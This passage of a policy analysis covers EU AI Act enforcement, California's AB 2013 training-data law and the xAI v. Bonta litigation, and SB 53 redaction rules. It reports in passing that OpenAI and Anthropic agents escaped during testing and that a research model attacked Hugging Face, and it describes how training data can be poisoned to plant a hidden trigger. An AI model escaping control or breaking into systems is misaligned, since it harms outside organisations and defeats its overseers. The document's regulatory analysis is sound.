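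Meta still has to obey the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and Commission guidelines suggest that it compare its measures with the Code's and explain the differences. According to the guidelines, such companies may also receive more requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects developers either to have signed or to be complying with all three chapters in another way. So signing is voluntary, but the Code sets the standard even for companies that don't sign, which may be why Meta objected to it.

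### What the public learns about training data

The public summary of training content must follow a template that the Commission published in July 2025. The template is an example of how a law can give a regulator and the public different levels of detail.

| | What the AI Office can request | What the public summary contains |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | The number of data points | One of three ranges, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) |
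| Scraped websites | How the developer obtained and selected the data | The 10% of web domains that supplied the most content |
| Licensed data | Its origin and main characteristics | Whether the developer has licences from rights holders, and for which types of content |
| Filtering | The methods of cleaning and filtering | A general description of the steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal material |

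A developer that trained on 15 trillion tokens ticks the same box as one that trained on 60 trillion. Neither has to reveal how it mixed its data sources, which is what a rival would most like to copy. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

The template protects trade secrets quite well, but it helps large rights holders much more than people whose work appears on small websites. If a developer scraped 2 million domains, its summary would list the largest 200,000. A novelist whose site ranks 300,000th couldn't tell from the summary whether the developer used her stories, while a newspaper with a huge archive probably could. California also requires a public summary of training data, under a law that xAI is challenging in court.

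The summary is also of little use for the safety purposes Belfield had in mind. It might briefly mention a dataset of biological sequences, but an official who wanted to know the dataset's size and how the developer had filtered it would have to request the technical documentation.

### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request the documents and information it needs to check whether a developer is complying. If these are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

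The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets officials who are evaluating a model request access to its source code, its weights and the computers that run it. They can also ask to inspect and alter the model's internal state while they use it. They can request all the access that the developer's own staff have, and more. American officials, by contrast, test the models that companies choose to bring them.

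The Commission may also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This stops the company from learning the test questions and training its model to pass them. But companies also use logs to detect theft of their model weights, so the AI Office will need very good security of its own whenever it uses this power.

The Commission can impose temporary measures before it opens a formal case, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if early evidence points to a violation and there's an urgent threat of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest. The FRONTIER Act would give the US Commerce Department a similar power, but with a higher threshold of "imminent catastrophic risk".

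A developer that breaks the rules, deliberately or through negligence, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if it ignores a request, refuses access to a model or gives a false, misleading or incomplete answer, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Without a penalty for incomplete answers, a company could respond to every question but leave out damaging information.

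These fines are large enough to change the calculation in the first section, where a developer stayed silent unless p × F exceeded $4 million. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is $600 million, so a 0.7% chance of paying it would make reporting worthwhile. The Commission will rarely impose the maximum, but even if the fine were a tenth of that, a 7% chance of paying it would be enough.

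Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects more corrective orders than big fines in the first year, as happened with the EU's data protection law. Weijdema thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a business more than a single fine.

The AI Office can also learn things that developers don't tell it. Engineers and contractors can use a secure inbox to send tips and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Many of them work in the United States, where EU employment law won't protect them, so anonymity may matter more than any legal right. Companies that build products on another company's model can also file complaints.

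### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and use its formal powers only when dialogue isn't enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The Commission sent its first formal requests under those powers on 24 August, three weeks after they took effect. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models, some of them Chinese, got questions about safety, while about 20 others were asked about copyright and training data. The second group hadn't published their training summaries or taken part in the informal dialogues, according to Mondaq.

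OpenAI and Anthropic also faced questions about the summer's break-ins. Officials said both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them publicly, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. OpenAI made its announcement a day after connecting its agents to the Hugging Face breach, so it notified the Commission well within the Code's five-day limit.

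Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the companies then handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which of them affected European companies, and how each developer had changed its risk assessments since. The replies arrived on 24 November.

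This sequence is good evidence for having both voluntary and mandatory disclosure. The companies gave an early warning without a formal demand, though the Code and the prospect of enforcement may have encouraged them. They didn't volunteer everything the regulator thought it needed, but the regulator could then require the rest.

In early December, the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, it hadn't opened any proceedings or fined anyone. It also hasn't published the companies' replies, their incident reports or any model evaluation results.

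The lack of public information makes the AI Office hard to judge. In July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, complained to Soares that Europe had met the Hugging Face breach with "silence". Officials had already heard from OpenAI, but the Alliance had no way to know. The AI Office could publish the number of incident reports it receives in each category, as the American states will do from 2027, without harming anyone's business.

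#### Does the Act apply to a test?

The planned cases may depend on whether the Act covers the break-ins. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The agents escaped during tests, and most of the attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* cites a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules while a model is in testing, but will once the model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a second theory, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

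The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. An agent that gets onto the internet is arguably in real-world conditions, though OpenAI never meant to test it there. The attack also involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which Arnold and Llerena list separately from the unreleased one. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, the exemption wouldn't cover its tests of that model.

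OpenAI could reply that the duty applies only to marketed models, and that regulators shouldn't reinterpret an exemption because an accident was embarrassing. For the research model, this seems to be the better reading of the Act. If a court agrees, the EU will have the same reporting gap as other jurisdictions, and lawmakers will have to close it by explicitly making escapes from testing reportable.

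### Trade secrets in the regulator's hands

A developer can't refuse to answer the AI Office on the grounds that the answer contains a trade secret. Article 78 of the Act requires officials, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect the information they receive, including source code. They may ask only for what is strictly necessary, must keep it secure and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules would limit the damage from a break-in like the one at CISA's chemical-security system. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the principle as giving sensitive information to narrower audiences in confidence and a summary to the public.

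Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that developers could obstruct the Act's transparency rules by claiming that basic facts about how a system works are proprietary. Under the Commission's new procedural rules, officials in formal proceedings can make a company justify each confidentiality claim, supply a readable version with the secrets removed, and briefly describe each deletion. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission decides to disclose material the company claimed was confidential, because it isn't secret or because a stronger public interest requires it, the company has a week to object.

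The procedural rules also cover cases where one developer's secrets are evidence against another. The accused developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole file but can't show it to their client. They could therefore challenge an unfavorable comparison between their client's security and a rival's without revealing the rival's methods to the client.

#### Sharing with other countries

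Article 78(5) lets the Commission and EU governments pass confidential information to regulators in other countries, provided they have a confidentiality agreement that gives adequate protection. Arnold and Llerena see this as an opportunity for the United States, because the AI Office will soon receive information that American officials lack. Since developers will already have reported it, sharing it would take little extra work.

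Sharing reports with American and British bodies may be difficult. The provision refers to "regulatory authorities", and the bodies with the most expertise, NIST's AI centre and the UK's AI Security Institute, aren't regulators. An agreement would have to settle whether they qualify. It would also need to limit who else could receive the reports, because a developer that had reported frankly to the Commission wouldn't want its report to reach the White House task force that refused to tolerate late notification. Under the provision, the Commission "may" share reports, so an American agency couldn't insist on receiving them.

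Relations between the two governments are also poor. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, Soares reports. But the information most worth exchanging, such as the technique an agent used to escape, is often not commercially sensitive. Officials could start by sharing that and leave out source code.

### Objections to the European system

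Businesses say the Act is too burdensome. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the EU to pause its main rules for two years. Lawmakers partly agreed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges that complying with the rules for high-risk systems had become a heavier burden than expected, but attributes this to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. The complaint is much weaker for frontier models, because only about ten companies received the safety questions, and a developer that can afford to train such a model can afford to write down why it thinks the model is safe.

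The vague reporting triggers are a more serious problem. "Without undue delay" could mean a day or a month, and the definition of a serious incident depends on harm that has already happened. The Code clarifies the timing for its signatories but still mostly limits reporting to past harm, since, like the Act, it doesn't require reports of near-misses.

Critics also doubt that the AI Office has enough people. In June it had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. It was adding another 38, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports, and a panel of 60 independent scientists advises it. The 40 safety staff amount to about four for each leading developer, which is enough to read every model report carefully but probably too few to evaluate several models at once while also fighting OpenAI and Anthropic in court.

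The AI Office also receives incident reports and gathers the evidence for fines. Aviation separates these two jobs to encourage candid reports. The EU offers an incentive, since the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. But a possible reduction in a fine is much weaker than the protection pilots get.

Finally, the companies that must follow the Code helped shape it. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained that AI developers had their own workshops with the drafters while most other participants had far less access. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and the result was demanding enough for Meta to reject it. Industry's preferences show most clearly in the rule that lets each signatory decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer can choose a high level,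 but it must justify that choice in an unredacted report to officials who can see what its competitors chose.

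## xAI v. Bonta: can training data be kept secret?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Three days before the law took effect, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing it. xAI argues that details of its training data are trade secrets and that the US Constitution protects them. A court ruled against xAI at an early stage of the case, but no court has decided whether the law is constitutional.

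### Why training data matters for safety

In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. It warns of untrustworthy data suppliers, maliciously altered data, and data that gradually stops matching the world the model works in.

Maliciously altering training data can be cheap. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, not copies of the pages. If a website's registration lapses, an attacker can buy the address and put up something else, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's version. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that $60 would have bought enough lapsed addresses to control 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images. An attacker may need to control even less data than that. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute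 and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 doctored documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase, and this worked about equally well on models of very different sizes.

The joint guidance recommends that organisations record where their data came from and use digital fingerprints to detect changes. Developers should also be able to assure customers that a model's training data contained nothing known to be compromised. They can do all of this without publishing the data.

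Hazardous biological data is a different problem because the data may be genuine. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports California, argues in its guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against models that help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Without some transparency, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has removed that data.

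Training data can also include personal information, which a model may repeat to strangers, and material that nobody had the right to use. Researchers found child sexual abuse images in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, point out that the public knows this only because outsiders could look inside the dataset. (Rashkovich is also a lawyer on a brief supporting California.)

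A short public summary would help with some of these risks much more than others.

| Risk | What a public summary could reveal | What an official would need to see in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Use of a dataset that researchers later find to be compromised | The files, their digital fingerprints and a record of changes |
| Hazardous biological data | Whether the developer used biological data and filtered it | Which sequences and papers it kept or removed |
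| Personal data | Whether there is any, and roughly what kind | Samples, and tests of how well the developer removed names |
| Unclear origin | The main sources, and whether the developer bought or licensed data | Contracts and download records |
| Test questions in the training data | When the developer collected the data | A search of the data for those questions |

No summary could reveal 250 bad documents among billions. If a developer published a list of the papers it had removed because they would help someone make a virus, that person could use the list to find them. A summary is most useful when it names a dataset that other people can already examine, as they could with the image dataset.

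### What California requires

The law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), applies to generative AI systems made available to Californians since January 2022. It has no computing or revenue threshold, so it covers small developers as well as frontier ones. It exempts systems used only for security, systems used only to operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

Everyone else must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind each system. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), which reprints long passages of the court's order, gives the 12 items it must cover:

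1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, for which a general range is enough;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
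9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why;
10. when the data was collected;
11. when the developer first used each dataset;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data generated artificially.

AB 2013 doesn't require developers to publish their datasets or say what share of the training data came from each source. But it doesn't specify how detailed their summaries must be, whereas the EU's template for training data specifies the ranges to use and the percentage of websites to list. AB 2013 also has no exception for trade secrets and no way for developers to give the state a fuller version in confidence.

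Enforcement is also uncertain. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the law has no enforcement provision, so the attorney general would probably have to sue under California's unfair competition law. LawAI found that he had neither issued guidance on the training data law nor tried to enforce it.

### What the companies posted

Hattingh (2026) notes in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries to comply. xAI was more grudging. On 30 December 2025, the day after it sued, it published a disclosure in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, a document mainly about safety. The company calls the disclosure "high-level" and "limited", and says it reveals no trade secrets.

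All three companies had already described their data in general terms in the documents they published with their 2025 models:

- OpenAI listed public internet data, data from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers had provided or generated.
- Anthropic listed public internet data, private data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who had agreed to share it, and data it had generated itself.
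- xAI listed public internet data, data that third parties had produced for it, data from users or contractors, and data it had generated itself.

These lists are almost interchangeable, and a rival would learn very little from any of them. Hattingh argues that if xAI had to disclose only about as much as OpenAI and Anthropic did, it would be highly unusual for such general information to count as a trade secret. This is a strong point against xAI, but it assumes that the other two companies' summaries are detailed enough to satisfy the law, which neither a court nor the attorney general has confirmed.

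Like the EU's summaries, those required by AB 2013 may not let people find their own work. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), an illustrator might learn a dataset's name and collection dates, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

### Taking property without compensation

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the fullest version of xAI's argument that AB 2013 does this. xAI claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods of cleaning them. It has employees sign confidentiality agreements and limits access to the data by role and by time. It argues that publishing these details about its datasets would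 let competitors identify and acquire sources they lack, which would destroy the trade secrets, and that California offers no compensation for the loss.

xAI makes this argument in two ways. The more ambitious is that publication is a "per se" taking, like seizing land, because the right to keep others out is the whole point of owning a secret. Hattingh knows of nobody who has ever won such a claim over a trade secret. The alternative is that AB 2013 is a "regulatory" taking, meaning a rule that damages the value of property so badly that the government must pay. Courts decide this by weighing the economic harm, the nature of the government's action, and whether the owner had reasonably expected to keep the property when investing in it.

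#### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

The leading case on the owner's expectations is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell a pesticide in the United States, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency data on its safety, which the company said had cost more than $23.6 million to produce. A 1978 amendment allowed the agency to disclose much of this data publicly and to consider it when rivals applied to sell similar products. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets could be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the government had taken them depended on what it had promised when Monsanto handed over the data:

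- **Before October 1972**, no law guaranteed confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it and there was no taking.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978**, companies could mark data as trade secrets and the law barred the agency from revealing them. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- **After September 1978**, Monsanto knew that the agency might use or disclose the data, and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell. There was no taking.

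The Court also refused to block the law, because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation. xAI argues that California has provided no way to claim compensation.

xAI started developing models in early 2023, before lawmakers introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and the governor signed the bill that September. For the datasets behind Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, xAI looks a lot like Monsanto after 1978. It knew the rule and chose to keep selling to Californians.

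xAI's claim is stronger for older models. AB 2013 reaches back to 2022, and as Hattingh points out, a company that entered the California market in 2023 can't now undo that choice. But xAI had not received the kind of explicit promise Monsanto received in 1972. Trade secret law stops people from stealing a secret or breaking a confidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the state will never require disclosure. Hattingh adds that California already required companies to disclose information such as the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware, and that it wasn't reasonable to assume a new industry would stay unregulated.

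#### Cigarettes and the list of ingredients

xAI's best precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had ordered tobacco companies to give the state the added ingredients in each brand of cigarette, in descending order of quantity. State officials could then publish the lists if they thought that doing so could reduce risks to public health. The companies objected that competitors could use the lists to copy their brands. A federal appeals court found an unconstitutional taking and struck the requirement down, though the judges in the majority didn't all give the same reasons.

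Cigarettes were already regulated and known to kill people, so the result shows that a serious public interest doesn't automatically override trade secret protection. xAI quotes the lead opinion's statement that a state wanting to destroy valuable trade secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect". Federal law already required the companies to give health officials a list of ingredients in confidence, which didn't destroy any secrets.

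The precedent has two limits. It comes from the First Circuit, which covers part of New England, so courts in California don't have to follow it. It also concerned a ranked list for every brand. The AI equivalent would be a list of every source in order of size, which is much more than AB 2013 expressly requires.

#### The judge's answer

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI hadn't identified any. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the company explained why unusual data would be valuable, but never claimed that it had unique datasets, a distinctive method of cleaning them, or much more or less data than its competitors. Its complaint conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's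 *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

A company can't describe its secrets in public court filings without losing them, so courts routinely seal documents and restrict who can read them. xAI's own motion cites a protective order of this kind for OpenAI's training data. xAI could ask for one too and then show the judge, in confidence, exactly what it fears losing.

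### Putting two descriptions through the test

Whether a description of training data is a trade secret depends largely on how detailed it is. Suppose a developer could describe the same data in two ways. The short version is, "We used public web pages, licensed text, computer code and synthetic data." The long version names 140 sources and gives the share of training from each, such as 38% from filtered web pages and 9% from a particular legal publisher's archive.

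| | One-line description | Full list with proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Do rivals already know it? | Yes, because most developers use the same kinds of data | Probably not |
| Would secrecy make it valuable? | No | Yes, because a rival could copy the mixture without paying for the experiments that found it |
| Has the company protected it? | Hardly, if it has published similar descriptions before | Yes, if only staff who need the list can see it |
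| Is it a trade secret? | Almost certainly not | Very likely |

The list could be a trade secret even if every source on it were public, because choosing and combining them well is valuable in itself.

AB 2013 requires something between these two versions. A summary doesn't need the percentages, but it must cover "the sources or owners of the datasets". If that means naming the legal publisher, a rival could go to the publisher and buy the same archive. This is the most convincing harm that xAI describes. It would be smaller if the developer had an exclusive contract, because the rival couldn't buy the data even if it knew the publisher's name. If the summary can say only "legal publishers", there is almost no harm.

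So the property claim depends heavily on how California reads its own law. The state told the district court that AB 2013 doesn't require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). If the state stands by that, xAI can publish a general description and keep the rest secret, which leaves it little to object to. But the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against xAI. This helped persuade Bernal that the company had a right to sue, the only point xAI won. Short official guidance with examples of acceptable summaries would settle more of this dispute than another year of litigation.

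### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, and companies have both. This doesn't make every disclosure law unconstitutional, or there would be no ingredient labels. Courts use one of three tests, depending on the kind of speech:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the hardest to pass. The state needs a compelling reason and must restrict speech as little as possible. Laws usually fail.
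- **Intermediate scrutiny**, from a 1980 case called *Central Hudson*, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial public interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test**, from a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, is the most lenient. It lets a state require factual, uncontroversial information about a product if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unjustified or too burdensome.

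xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that AB 2013 forces it to publish statements it would rather not make, and that the exemptions for aviation and security systems favour some ideas over others. It also suspects that the state wants to influence what Grok says by exposing "biased" training data to criticism.

Bernal thought that a duty to inform the public directly would normally face strict scrutiny, but that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech because it helps people decide which product to use. Before relying on a model for medical questions, for example, someone might want to know whether its developer trained it on medical data. He found nothing in the law about controlling what models say. The phrase about biased data that xAI had quoted came from a trade union federation that supported the bill.

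He then applied the intermediate test and wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of information about training data. But he left open whether summaries help consumers enough and whether California was asking for more than it needed. On this claim, xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which falls short of being likely to win.

xAI is right that most people will never read a training summary and would learn more from test results. But the summary doesn't have to interest most people to be useful. A hospital choosing software might read it carefully, and so might a journalist who knows that one of the named datasets contains illegal images. Test results also can't tell anyone whether a model learned from stolen medical records.

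### Vagueness

A law must also tell people clearly enough what they have to do. xAI complains that AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and that a "high-level summary" could be 100 words or 100 pages. The 12 items aren't a complete list, so a company could cover them all and still break the law. One part of the statute refers to data used to "train" a system and another to data used in its "development". Data used in development could include many datasets that the company tried and rejected.

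Bernal wasn't persuaded, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint with no apparent difficulty. He reasoned that even an incomplete list of required items makes a law clearer. He didn't decide what the difference between "train" and "development" means, and said the court would need more evidence about how the industry uses those words.

xAI's complaint about length seems reasonable to me as a criticism of the drafting, even if it fails as a constitutional claim. A company that guesses wrong in one direction may break the law, and if it guesses wrong in the other it permanently loses a secret. California could reduce this risk by warning a company and giving it time to correct its summary before suing.

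### What the ruling didn't decide

A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that protects someone during a lawsuit. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and that an order would be fair and in the public interest. Bernal stopped at the first requirement because xAI hadn't yet shown it would probably win. He did not rule that AB 2013 is constitutional, and xAI can still gather evidence, identify particular secrets under seal and win at trial.

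### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, in March 2026. The case is No. 26-1591. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports that the company's opening brief in May called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom".

Much of the argument concerns *Stolfi*, a 2025 case in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report how they set their prices. The court treated those reports as commercial speech, and Bernal relied on its reasoning. xAI has asked the Supreme Court to hear the drug companies' appeal.

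xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which it filed in the drug case, contains its best argument about speech. If a state can demand any facts about a product that would reduce the gap between what sellers and buyers know, there is hardly anything it can't demand. Shoppers would love to know how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag, or whether Apple's suppliers obey labour laws. Coca-Cola's formula would be at risk too. On this view, commercial speech should mean speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement, and a company that isn't advertising should be free to say nothing.

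In its brief, xAI also challenges *Stolfi*'s reasoning on property. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that drug companies couldn't reasonably expect to keep their secrets from the state because their industry is highly regulated. xAI argues that this reasoning threatens every company in a regulated industry. It could add that the reasoning applies less well to AI developers, who were barely regulated in early 2023.

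California replies that facts which help people choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a supporting brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summary to an ingredient label and notes that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. xAI says that it has no commercial motive to publish the summary, but the same is true of tobacco companies and health warnings. Companies already volunteer the facts that help them sell, so a disclosure law is useful mainly for facts that don't.

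The brief also tries to distinguish this case from one that another of Musk's companies won. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked much of a California law that made social media companies explain how they handled hate speech, extremism and other controversial content. Answering would have meant taking a position on a heated political question, whereas a company that states how much data it used, or whether it licensed the data, isn't giving an opinion. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology therefore wants the court to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test, which Bernal had declined to use.

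Other supporters of the law include the Knight Institute, whose *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that people need the information as citizens as well as consumers. A group of AI researchers also told the court that undisclosed training data can hide personal information, illegal material and test questions that make a model look better than it is, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

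I think California has the better argument about speech, because the information is factual and relates to a product that people are choosing. But xAI reasonably worries about how far required disclosure could go. The comparison with an ingredient label suggests a limit, since a label lists what is in a cola without giving the recipe. A summary could likewise name the general sources of training data without revealing their proportions or the filtering methods.

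Three Ninth Circuit judges heard the case on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that they appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited the circuit's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judges' questions are an imperfect guide to their votes. The court hadn't published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and AB 2013 remains in force.

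### What a win would mean for each side

If California wins the appeal, the case will go back to Bernal and xAI will have to produce evidence about its own data. Other states would have good reason to copy AB 2013, since its requirement of a high-level summary would have survived a well-funded challenge. But they couldn't safely require much more. The decision wouldn't establish that a state could demand the list of 140 sources with percentages, and a company fighting such a demand could still rely on *Philip Morris*.

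The effect of a win for xAI would depend on the court's reasoning. If the court found the law too vague, California could fix it by adding definitions and a sample form. If the court found that AB 2013 takes trade secrets, lawmakers would probably have to exempt them or pay for them. The state frontier AI laws would survive such a ruling much more easily because they already exempt trade secrets from what developers must publish, and Hattingh thinks their focus on catastrophic risk also makes them safer from legal challenge. xAI's property and speech claims challenge the law only as it applies to xAI, so an order on those claims might not help other developers at first, though they could soon bring similar claims.

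A broad ruling on speech would damage public disclosure the most. If courts applied strict scrutiny whenever a company had to publish facts outside an advertisement, California's requirement that frontier developers publish their safety frameworks could be struck down. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* warns that xAI's argument could also undermine disclosure rules in finance, the environment, and health and safety.

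Confidential reports to governments would be legally much safer under any of these outcomes, because a developer that still has its secret would struggle to show that the state had taken it. xAI itself distinguishes reports to a government from public disclosure when it argues that *Stolfi* shouldn't decide its case, though it also attacked the drug-reporting law in the Supreme Court. If a court accepted this distinction, lawmakers would have a reason to ask for training data in confidence.

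Under *Monsanto*, if a law promises a developer that officials will keep its data secret, the developer can reasonably rely on that promise, and a government that later publishes the data may owe the developer compensation. Lawmakers should therefore decide at the start when officials may release information, for example if a dataset turns out to be poisoned and other companies are using it. Oregon's drug law has a similar provision, which has officials weigh the public interest case by case before they release a trade secret.

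California could add confidential reporting to AB 2013 without waiting for the Ninth Circuit. An official with access to the full list of datasets could check whether a developer had used a compromised dataset or removed dangerous biological data, which no public summary can establish. Confidential reporting wouldn't help the illustrator looking for her drawings or a customer comparing two chatbots, so it could supplement the public summary but not replace it.

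## What developers may withhold from safety reports

California lets AI developers remove sensitive passages from the safety documents it requires them to publish. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Publishing these documents in full might reveal the developer's methods to rivals and its weaknesses to hackers, but unlimited redaction might leave readers with almost no information.

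The redaction clause in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows only redactions that are necessary to comply with another law or to protect:

- the developer's trade secrets;
- the developer's cybersecurity;
- public safety;
- US national security.

A developer can't remove a passage merely because it is embarrassing or might help someone sue. The developer must describe in the published version what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the information. It must also keep the full text for five years.

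A developer that removes two paragraphs on how it tests for biological risk could write in their place, "We removed details of the test because they would show an attacker which steps we consider hardest." Readers would then know what was missing and why. Writing only "confidential" would arguably break the law, because confidentiality alone isn't a permitted ground.

Martinez, a legal commentator, points out that the redaction clause covers only documents that developers publish. It gives them no right to redact the incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use that they send to the state. This could be awkward for a developer bound by a non-disclosure agreement with a supplier. But the developer writes these short documents itself, so it can usually leave out the supplier's secrets.

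### Who can check a redaction?

In California, hardly anyone outside the company can check whether a redaction is justified. SB 53 doesn't give officials a right to see the full text, and it has no procedure for contesting a redaction. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", and an unjustified redaction would presumably make a document non-compliant. He can also subpoena records during an investigation, and the unredacted text should still exist because developers must keep it for five years. But he would first need a reason to suspect the redaction, and the best evidence is likely to be in the redacted passage.

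New York and Illinois copied California's clause almost word for word. The main differences are in who else might see the full text.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who regularly sees the full text | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | An outside auditor, from 2028 |
| Officials' access under the law | No express right | No express right, though the regulator can make new rules | Only a redacted copy of the auditor's report |
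| Trade secret risks when officials pass on incident reports | Officials must "strongly consider" them | Officials may consider them | Officials must "strongly consider" them |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's draft bill would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division ask for the unredacted framework, according to *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, an article on the legal website Lawfare (Hattingh, 2025). The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), does not give them that right. It does allow the state's new AI office to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks (New York State Senate). If the office required unredacted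 versions, it would close most of the gap in officials' access without a new law.

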